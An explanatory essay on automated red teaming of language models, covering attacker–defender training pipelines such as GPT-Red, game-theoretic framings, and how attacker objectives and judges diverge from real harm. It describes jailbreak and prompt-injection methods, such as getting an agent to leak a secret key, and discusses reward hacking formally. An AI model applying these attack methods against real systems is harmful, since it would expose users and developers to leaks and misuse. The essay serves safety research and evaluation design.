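# Automated red teaming when attacker and defender objectives diverge

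## How automated red teaming works and which games describe it

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another misbehave. The name comes from security work, where a red team attacks its own side's defences to find the weak points. The first red teams for language models were people who typed hostile or awkward requests into a chatbot and noted which ones got a bad answer. This was slow and expensive, so developers have handed much of the searching to a second language model, which can write and try hundreds of thousands of inputs.

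Automated red teaming mostly searches for two kinds of failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that the model follows even though it comes from someone without the authority to give it. The instruction is often in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

The defender is the developer of the model under attack, and also the model itself when it learns as a player in a game. The training attacker is the automated system that searches for failures during testing or training. The real attacker is anyone who tries to misuse the finished product for their own aims. The developer builds the training attacker but has to guess what the real attacker will be like.

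### One round of the search

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot that guides children through a treasure hunt. The hunt ends with a password, "heron", which the museum has instructed the chatbot not to reveal. Before opening day, the museum wants to know whether a visitor could talk the chatbot into revealing it.

A round starts with a seed request, which states what the attack should achieve, such as getting the guide to reveal the password. The training attacker turns the seed into a message that a visitor might type. The target model, here the chatbot, replies, and a judge labels the reply. In this case the judge can be a short program that returns 1 if the reply contains "heron" and 0 otherwise. Finally, an update adjusts the attacker's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) to make messages like those that scored 1 more likely. The usual method is reinforcement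 learning, in which a system tries many outputs and shifts towards those that earn a reward.

This example involves three quantities. The harm criterion, H, is whether a child who has not finished the hunt learns the password, which is what the museum wants to prevent. The judge's verdict, J, is whether the password appears in the reply. The surrogate objective, S, is the score that the attacker maximises in training, and it often combines J with other terms, such as a penalty for malformed messages. The three mostly move together, but a reply about wading birds would count as a leak under J even though no child would learn the password from it.

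Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced the basic pipeline in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. This classifier, the judge, was a smaller language model trained on conversations in which paid testers tried to provoke chatbots. When the researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, its reward rose with the classifier's estimated probability that the answer was offensive, but an output without a question mark earned a flat −3, so even in this early system S depended on more than J.

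A round in 2026 has more steps. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the one that OpenAI used to train an attacker of that name:

1. The system draws a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, usually the result of a tool call (what comes back when the model runs a search or opens a file), and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key.
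3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. Only the version it finally submits counts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the scenario, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach. These earn zero.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
6. The attacker earns its reward for reaching the goal, the defender for resisting and for finishing the work it was doing.
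7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The judge depends on the task. Some of the scenarios that Wallace and colleagues built resemble the museum's, in that the defender must never reveal a PIN and a program can check whether it did. Such a program cannot recognise dangerous advice, so for jailbreaks they scored each reply against a written rubric for how close it came to a maximally harmful answer.

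### Measurement and training

A developer can use the attacks this process produces to find specific vulnerabilities and to collect data for building safer systems, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes both uses. In the first, red teaming estimates how unsafe a model is. In the second, the attacker is a training opponent whose attacks become examples the model learns from.

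The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. Publications differ a good deal in what they count as one attempt. Wallace and colleagues, in their experiments on how attackers use extra queries, count the test cases on which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's blog post about the same system, averages over all attempts. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measures success over 7,826 harmful intents and counts a success only when a majority of three judge models agrees. Its strongest attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of intents.

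If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who reads the replies can improve. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its work in sequence did better than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

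A model's measured failure rate can vary widely between tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its model from the summer of 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same model a failure rate of 27.0% on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, and gives the newer GPT-6 Astra a rate of 8.5%. The Gray Swan benchmark used indirect injections, which are planted in material that the model reads, and counted a scenario as lost if any of fifteen attempts succeeded. Its attacks also came from a source other than GPT-Red, which had helped to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not contradict each other, and neither measures how often the model fails in general.

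That last difference is where the two uses of red teaming conflict. A model trained against an attacker tends to score well against that attacker, however it performs against others. OpenAI reported that one class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows progress on that class but is weak evidence about other attacks. Developers therefore hold some attacks back from training. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger. For Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Testing with a held-out attacker can reveal that a model has learned to resist only the attacker it trained against. It is less useful for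 finding weaknesses that both attackers miss, and they may miss the same ones if similar judges rewarded them.

### From 2022 to 2026

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing attacks on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The simplest was to ask a language model for a list of questions, with no examples. Half a million such questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Showing the attacker earlier successes raised the rate, as did training it to imitate them. Reinforcement learning raised it most, to over 40%. Since the chatbot was the same throughout, the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker searched poorly.

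In the run that reached 40%, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. The attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept repeating it. Perez and colleagues limited this repetition by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from the model they started with. A heavier penalty produced more varied questions but fewer successful ones.

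Much of the later work sought attacks that were both varied and strong. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) traces this work through methods that treat red teaming as a search problem, methods that reward the attacker for novelty, and methods that feed the target's replies back to the attacker. Other researchers searched directly over strings of characters. That approach often needs access to the target's internals and many queries, and its results transfer poorly to new models, as Wallace and colleagues note. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) blamed the attacks' loss of variety on the fixed target and proposed that attacker and defender both keep learning over multi-turn conversations.

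By the end of 2025, attackers trained by reinforcement learning were part of product development. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one aimed at the company's browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, receive a full record of the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced, and revise the draft. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks take many steps and success shows only at the end. OpenAI used the attacks it found to retrain the agent, then repeated the process.

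In July 2026, GPT-Red extended this to many defenders at once and used computation comparable to that of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI reports that on a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the blog post.

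In 2026, large developers usually train an attacker that can query its target repeatedly, use it alongside human testers, and feed its output into both training and evaluation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and planned to continue automated red teaming after release. A June 2026 report from Anthropic covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty and tests against adaptive attackers.

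Researchers have started to automate the remaining fixed parts of red teaming. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains an attacker that accepts any goal stated in ordinary language, including goals not used in training. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) have a coding agent rewrite the attack strategy instead of single prompts, which raised average success on unseen models by 17.0 percentage points over the best rival method. *TriPlay-RL* trains the judge together with the attacker and the defender.

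### The games

Game theory describes situations in which each side adapts to the other, so that the best action for either depends on what the other does. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player can choose at random, which is called a mixed strategy. For example, a guard might toss a coin to decide which gate to watch.

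A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given what the other player does. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a bet between two friends. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Two drivers who meet at a junction may disagree about who goes first, but both lose from a collision. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, such as two oncoming drivers both keeping to the right.

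In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) moves first and commits to the strategy that is best for it, expecting the other player (the follower) to observe that strategy and best-respond. The economist von Stackelberg was thinking of markets, and *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) gives the example of one firm that announces how much it will sell and a second firm that then sets its own output.

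A player can gain a lot by moving first and being seen to do so. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a small game. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose simultaneously, the row player should pick a, which gives a higher payoff than b in either column (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2). The column player can work this out and picks c, to get 1 instead of 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (a, c), where the row player gets 1.

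Now suppose the row player publicly commits to playing a with probability p and b otherwise. The column player expects p from choosing c and 1 − p from choosing d, and so chooses d as long as p is no more than ½. (At p = ½ the two are equal, and the standard definition breaks the tie in favour of the leader, here the row player. A p slightly below ½ would do almost as well without relying on this rule.) When the column player chooses d, the row player expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The best commitment is therefore p = ½, which gives an expected payoff of 2.5. Committing to play b half the time helps the row player, even though b is worse than a in every column, because it leads the column player to choose d.

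The advantage of commitment disappears in a zero-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues cite the standard result that Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games. Whether commitment matters therefore depends on whether the players' interests are exactly opposed, which in red teaming depends on how the developer writes the rewards. OpenAI's rewards were often symmetric for direct prompt injections. Elsewhere, Wallace and colleagues describe them as typically asymmetric, and when the attacker's goal and the defender's task are checked separately, both sides can fail in the same round.

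Finding the best commitment is an instance of a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is that another variable solves a second optimisation problem. A city that sets a road toll faces one, since drivers will choose their cheapest route once they know the toll. For a defender with model weights θ facing an attack a, the ideal version reads:

minimise H(θ, a) over θ, where a maximises the attacker's own payoff given θ.

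If the attacker's payoff is H, the problem becomes an ordinary zero-sum game over H. In training, S replaces the attacker's payoff.

### Who moves first

Published papers differ on which side moves first. In the security games of Korzhyk and colleagues, the defenders are airport police, who move first by committing to a randomised schedule of checkpoints. An attacker studies the schedule before choosing a target. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) finds that models of computer security commonly use the same order. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), which deals with spearphishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipient), the attacking agent moves first and the defending agent responds.

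Most work on training language models also has the attacker move first. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the attacker begin each round but analyses the game through its Nash equilibrium. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) builds the order of moves into the solution and requires the defender to give the best reply to each possible prompt separately. Its bilevel problem nests the defender's problem inside the attacker's, the reverse of the one above. Ma and colleagues have the two sides take turns through a dialogue.

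*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) makes a distinction that resolves most of the conflict. In a Stackelberg game, the follower sees the leader's whole strategy, including the probabilities of actions not taken. In an extensive-form game, where players take turns, the second player sees only the move actually made. A chatbot is like this second player because it sees only the prompt it receives, not the others the attacker might have sent. The prompt is therefore closer to a move in an extensive-form game than to a Stackelberg leader's commitment to a strategy.

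The chatbot's weights, however, are fixed before the first visitor arrives, and they determine how likely it is to give any particular answer to any prompt. If the developer has published the weights, an attacker can download the model and study it. If not, the attacker can still send prompts and observe the answers, much as someone planning a robbery might record police patrols. Within any one conversation the attacker moves first, but over the life of a deployed model the defender does, because the museum has to settle on its chatbot before the children start trying as many prompts as they like.

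Watching the defender takes effort, and Korzhyk and colleagues point out that when attackers act without doing so, a game of simultaneous moves may describe the situation better. A defender's commitment also lasts only until the defender can revise it. A developer cannot change published weights on machines that already hold a copy, but a company that serves a model from its own computers can retrain it after an attack, as OpenAI does with its browser agent. The attacker used in training also often sees more than a real one could. OpenAI's attacker, for example, read the browser agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

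The order of moves also determines what each player needs to know. If the defender moves first, the attacker only has to observe the defence and choose the best reply. The defender has to predict that reply, which, as Korzhyk and colleagues stress, requires knowing the attacker's payoffs. In automated red teaming, the developer uses S, the score it has written for the training attacker, in place of these unknown payoffs.

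## What it means for the attacker's objective to diverge from harm

A developer writes S hoping it will lead the training attacker to the worst failures. Whether it does depends on how S relates to three other quantities: the harm criterion H, the judge's verdict J and the real attacker's payoff, which is what an actual visitor gains from an attack minus the effort and risk. For the museum, H could be the share of children who learn the password too early. The developer can compute S and J for every attack and measure H with some difficulty, but can only guess at the real attacker's payoff.

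Against a given defender θ, S diverges from H when the attacks that maximise S are not those that maximise H:

argmaxₐ S(θ, a) ≠ argmaxₐ H(θ, a),

where argmaxₐ stands for the set of attacks a with the highest value. Ties make some divergences worse than others. If S gives top marks to only some of the most harmful attacks, a perfect search still finds one of them. If S also gives top marks to a lesser attack, a perfect search can stop there and never reach the worst.

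S and H can differ in value without diverging. If S = 10H − 3, they are equal only when H is one third, yet they rank every attack in the same order. They can also rank weaker attacks differently without diverging, as long as the same attacks rank highest on both. Perez and colleagues gave a flat −3 to outputs without a question mark, which causes a divergence when the most harmful attack is a statement but not when it is a question.

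The definition names a defender because the same S can work well against one defender and badly against another. An untrained guide reveals the password by printing it, and a program that searches for "heron" detects this. Suppose the museum then trains the guide until it never prints the word. The worst remaining replies describe the bird so well that a child can name it, but the program scores them all 0, so training against S has created a divergence between S and harm.

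### A worked example

Suppose the training attacker can send three attacks and S is simply J.

| Attack | The guide's reply | J | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions a heron while chatting about the museum's pond | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Includes "heron" in a long list of birds, from which one child in ten guesses the password | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Never uses the word, but gives clues that eight children in ten can solve | 0 | 0.8 |

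Two of the three attacks succeed, a success rate of 67%. Almost all the harm comes from attack 3, which the museum recorded as a failure. No attack that maximises S also maximises H.

Suppose two developers each improve the guide. The first trains it to resist attacks 1 and 2, which lowers the success rate from 67% to zero but leaves the worst harm at 0.8. The second fixes only attack 3, so the worst harm falls to 0.1 while the success rate stays at 67%. Anyone who compared the guides by success rate would choose the first, even though it still gives the password away to eight children in ten.

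### Three kinds of divergence, and weak search

S diverges from J when the developer adds other terms to the judge's verdict. If the museum penalises long messages and attack 2 needs one, the attacker will favour attack 1 even though the judge scores both equally. This kind of divergence is the easiest to detect because the developer can compare S and J for every attack.

J diverges from H when the judge makes mistakes that affect which attacks rank highest. Attack 1 is a false positive, which inflates the success rate and wastes the defender's effort. Attack 3 is a false negative, which hides a failure. The attacker gets no reward for it, so training also steers the search away from it. Someone has to check the outcomes to detect either kind of error.

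The training attacker's objective can differ from a real attacker's even when S, J and H agree perfectly. A training attacker that maximises H looks for the worst thing anyone could do, whereas a real visitor pursues their own goal. A child who wants the prize will use attack 3, so the child's goal and H favour the same attack. A teenager who wants a silly screenshot has no use for the password and will try something else. The attack with the highest H may be one that nobody has a reason to attempt, while visitors try a milder one every day. This difference in aims is separate from a difference in access, such as a training attacker's ability to read private reasoning that outsiders cannot see.

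Weak search is a different problem, in which the attacker has the right objective but optimises it poorly. An attacker rewarded with H itself could still miss attack 3 by never trying it, and more computation or a better method would help. When S equals J, more computation only strengthens the attacker's tendency to avoid attack 3. The two problems are easy to confuse in image classification, where attackers usually maximise a smooth stand-in loss instead of the error itself.

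If someone, perhaps a human tester, already knows of a serious failure that the search missed, the developer can score that failure under S to help tell whether weak search or divergence explains the miss. A high score points to weak search, because the attacker would have received a high reward for finding the failure. A low score points to divergence, because finding it would have brought little reward.

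### Can any proxy be safe to maximise?

A developer might hope for an S that the attacker could push as hard as it liked without ever losing ground on H. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. For a training attacker, a policy is the set of probabilities with which it sends each possible message. Write V_S(π) for the expected score of policy π under S, and V_H(π) for its expected score under H. The pair S and H is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

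V_S(π) < V_S(π′) and V_H(π) > V_H(π′).

If it contains no such two policies, the pair is unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as hacking.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms.

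Once policies may randomise freely, only trivial pairs are unhackable. Either one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, or the two rewards rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both cases.)

The three museum attacks show why. Suppose a judge much better than the museum's program rounds H correctly and scores the attacks 0, 0 and 1. Its scores never reverse H's ordering of single attacks. An attacker that always sends attack 2 has an expected score of 0 and causes expected harm of 0.1. An attacker that sends attack 3 a tenth of the time and attack 1 otherwise has an expected score of 0.1 and causes expected harm of 0.08, so switching from attack 2 to this mixture raises the score and lowers the harm.

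The general argument works because expected values are linear in probabilities. On a scale from the least harmful attack to the most harmful, attack 2 is one eighth of the way up under H (0.1 out of 0.8) and at the bottom under the rounding judge. If a policy mixes attacks 1 and 3 and sends attack 3 with a probability between zero and one eighth, the judge ranks it above attack 2 and H ranks it below. Such disagreements disappear only if both rewards put every policy at the same point on the scale, and then they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can depend on past events, and they use a longer one to reach the same conclusion for policies that cannot.

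Restricting the set of policies helps in some cases, but excluding those that score badly under S does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that the impossibility still holds if a developer considers only policies within any fixed margin of the best one, on the grounds that training would not settle on worse ones. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The proof requires only that a set leave room to shift probabilities slightly in every direction, and both of these sets do.

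If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, a non-trivial unhackable partner for H always exists. The rounding judge is one, if the attacker must choose a single attack from the three. But a particular judge may still be hackable. The museum's program is hackable over the same three attacks, because it ranks attack 1 above attack 3. With a finite set, the developer can check whether a judge is unhackable by comparing pairs of attacks from a stored list whose harm it has measured.

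Unhackability is a much stronger requirement than the absence of divergence, because it covers every pair of policies, while divergence concerns only the top-ranked attacks. The rounding judge is hackable over random mixtures, yet attack 3 maximises both that judge's score and H. The theorem therefore does not imply that red teaming with an imperfect S must fail, and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice.

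They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts complex behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward. An optimiser is unlikely to find such behaviours, and they see little to worry about if it misses them. This is reasonable for a household robot, since nobody is hurt when it fails to discover a very good behaviour. In red teaming, however, an attack with low S and high H is a serious failure that the search has missed and that a real attacker may find.

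### How often judges are wrong about harm

Researchers rarely measure H directly, because that would mean letting the harm happen. Instead, they compare judges with human ratings or use questions with known answers.

The crudest judges count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested one such judge on 1,361 replies that people had rated for jailbreak success on a scale from 0 to 1. It overstated success by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39). Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as 0 and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is. It overstated success by only 0.012, while OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.161.

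The choice of judge can change how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Translation-based attacks ranked first, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. They ranked last, with 4 successes (2.7%), when a larger language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers reviewed 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English without answering it. These are false positives of the same kind as attack 1 at the museum. The true success rate may differ from 2.7%, since nobody had checked the stricter judge against human labels in this setting.

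Estimates for the better judges vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges from recent research on two sets of human-labelled replies. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes) with recall (the share of real successes that the judge flags). On a set of 400 replies that included refusals, F1 ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On the other set, which had 330 replies and no refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes.

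*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is far more pessimistic. It reports human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks, and finds that four judges did, on average, only slightly better than chance. Much of the gap between this result and Mu's probably comes from the choice of replies. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The near-chance figure therefore measures how well judges sort replies that already look suspicious, not their overall error rate. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the flagged replies people found harmful: its counts give 1,437 of 6,642, or about 22%, but its text puts the share at 78%.

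In the same study, human-rated harm stayed roughly flat as the attacker optimised. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each one could produce a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a hundred harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

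Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they asked one model the same 50 unaltered requests a hundred times each. Every request succeeded at least once by the refusal-phrase check, compared with 50% by the stricter judge and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Repetition therefore exposed some real failures and many false ones.

Because people labelled only flagged replies, *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not count misses like attack 3. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) looked for such misses in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in a different style. People who labelled the rewritten replies agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. In the worst case, a judge that had missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies missed 18 after the rewriting. Another judge, LLaMA Guard, was barely affected. If a judge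 is sensitive to style, a defender could appear safer after training just because its style had changed.

New attacks and defences often change how replies read, so *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) proposes that researchers check around 100 examples by hand each time. A sample of this size would expose a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, but would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies.

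### Answers that comply but do not help

Human labels can also differ from H. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack, and checked whether the answers were correct. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92% compared with the unrestricted model. An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how useful its answers were.

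This gap has narrowed for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared three Llama models, but the two studies differ in several ways. Most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues used came from experienced red-teamers, and each was scored by its best result across ten ways of asking.

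Both studies rely on exam-style questions, which are only an indirect measure of real harm, but they suggest that a judge's errors depend on the defender. When a weak model complies, its answer may well be useless, so a judge that counts compliance will overstate the harm. The same judge may be about right for a strong model. A developer that discounts its results because it knows its judge overstates harm should therefore not apply the same discount to its next model.

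### When two success rates can be compared

Two success rates may not be comparable even when the judge is fairly accurate. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), they are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Published comparisons can easily measure different quantities for different methods. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The paper drew 392 replies to each request for its own method and judged the most promising one, but drew only one reply per request for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two reported rates are weak evidence of which method is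 better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the baseline from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which had tried each unaltered request once. When they tried each request 50 times, still without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded against one of the safest models in the comparison. The best jailbreak had reached 88%, although under a different judge.

Judge error can spoil a comparison even when the quantities match. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge flags, and f the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The expected success rate is then

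tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 0.46 and 0.60, which imply that the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first system, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. The first system looks considerably safer only because the judge errs differently on the two. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both.

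Even when a judge correctly finds that a model complied, the request itself may have been harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A developer usually wants a training attacker to find many different failures, but S often scores one attack at a time. If an attacker mixes several attacks, its expected reward is an average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. No policy therefore earns a higher expected reward than repeating a single top-scoring attack. An attacker that sends the museum's guide only attack 1 succeeds every time, but the museum learns about just one harmless quirk.

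Perez and colleagues saw this repetition when their attacker kept asking questions about being invisible. Weak search may have contributed, since other questions might have scored even higher. But S also did not reward the attacker for finding a second kind of question once it had found one that worked. A fixed target makes the repetition worse because the same attack keeps working.

Perez and colleagues penalize the attacker for drifting from the starting model, which deliberately makes S diverge from J. Under the standard form of such a penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of sending each attack by exp(r/β), where r is the attack's reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model sends the three museum attacks equally often, the reward is J, and β is 0.5. The trained attacker will then send attacks 1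 and 2 about 47% of the time each, and attack 3 about 6% of the time. The penalty preserves variety among the attacks that the judge counts, but attack 3 still becomes much rarer than before training.

A bonus for novelty has a similar weakness. Suppose S = J + 0.5D, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how few words a message shares with earlier ones. Attack 1 scores 1.5 whenever the attacker rewords it entirely, and attack 3 never scores more than 0.5. The attacker can earn most of the bonus by rewording one harmless trick, and a list of its messages would look varied. A meaningless string of new words would also earn 0.5, the most attack 3 can score, so a badly weighted bonus can push an attacker towards gibberish.

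## Why maximising a stand-in loss can miss real failures

Image classification is convenient for studying divergence because the harm is easy to measure. A classifier labels each image, and an attacker changes the image slightly, within a fixed limit, to try to get a wrong label. A changed image that succeeds is an adversarial example. H is the classification error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if right. Testers know the right labels, so J equals H and any divergence must come from S.

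Attackers need a separate objective S because the error is hard to maximise directly. The usual search methods follow a slope, but the error is flat everywhere except where the label changes, and there it jumps from 0 to 1. The attacker and defender therefore both use a smooth stand-in, or surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. In standard adversarial training, the attacker changes each image to raise the cross-entropy, and the defender adjusts the classifier's weights to lower it. Since both use the same loss, the game is zero-sum.

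Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that one smooth loss cannot serve both players.

### Upper bounds

With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classifier's error on every input. If the classifier picks a wrong label, the error is 1. That label has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right label has a probability of at most ½ and the loss is at least 1. If the classifier picks the right label, the error is 0, and the loss cannot be negative.

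The stand-in loss is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate, so lowering it helps the defender. If the average loss is 0.1 bits, the classifier is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. But raising the loss doesn't guarantee the attacker an error, because an input with a loss of 9 bits can still get the right label.

The museum could face the same asymmetry. Suppose it scores a reply 1 if it mentions, describes or hints at any bird, and 0 otherwise. Every reply that gives away the password, "heron", scores 1, so a guide that always scores 0 never leaks it. But an attacker that maximises this score can stop once the guide mentions gulls, without having found a reply that leaks the password.

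### A thousand labels

Robey and colleagues illustrate the attacker's problem with a classifier that has many possible labels. With 1,000 labels, the attacker might have to choose between these two changes to an image:

| Change | Probability of the right label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Error | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0 | 9.83 |
| B | 0.4999 | 0.5001 | 1 | 1.0003 |

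Suppose an attacker can change a classifier's input in two ways. Change A leaves the classifier almost completely unsure, but the right label is still slightly ahead. Change B makes the classifier output a wrong label. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the failure. More computation would not help, because A has the higher cross-entropy.

The number of labels limits how large the cross-entropy loss can be when a classifier is right. A classifier with K labels that is right gives the correct label a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log₂ K, which is 9.97 bits for 1,000 labels and 3.32 bits for ten. A loss above this limit means the prediction is wrong, and a loss below 1 bit means it is right. The loss can be misleading only between these two values, where the prediction may be right or wrong. Robey and colleagues' claim that the loss can be arbitrarily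 large while the error is zero therefore holds only if the number of labels can grow without limit.

With two labels, the ambiguous range disappears, and maximising a loss of this type is the same as minimising the correct label's lead over the other. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence.

Maximising cross-entropy can miss a real failure even with only three labels, as Robey and colleagues show with a small linear classifier. It gives the original input scores of 1, 0 and 0, where the first label is the right one. The attacker that maximises cross-entropy alters the input so that the scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, and the classifier still picks the right label. Another change to the input, of the same size, gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third label. The failed attack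 has the higher cross-entropy, at 1.40 bits compared with 1.33 for the successful one. Cross-entropy depends on the combined probability of all the wrong labels, whereas an error requires only one of them to overtake the right label. The successful attack raised the score of one wrong label and lowered the other.

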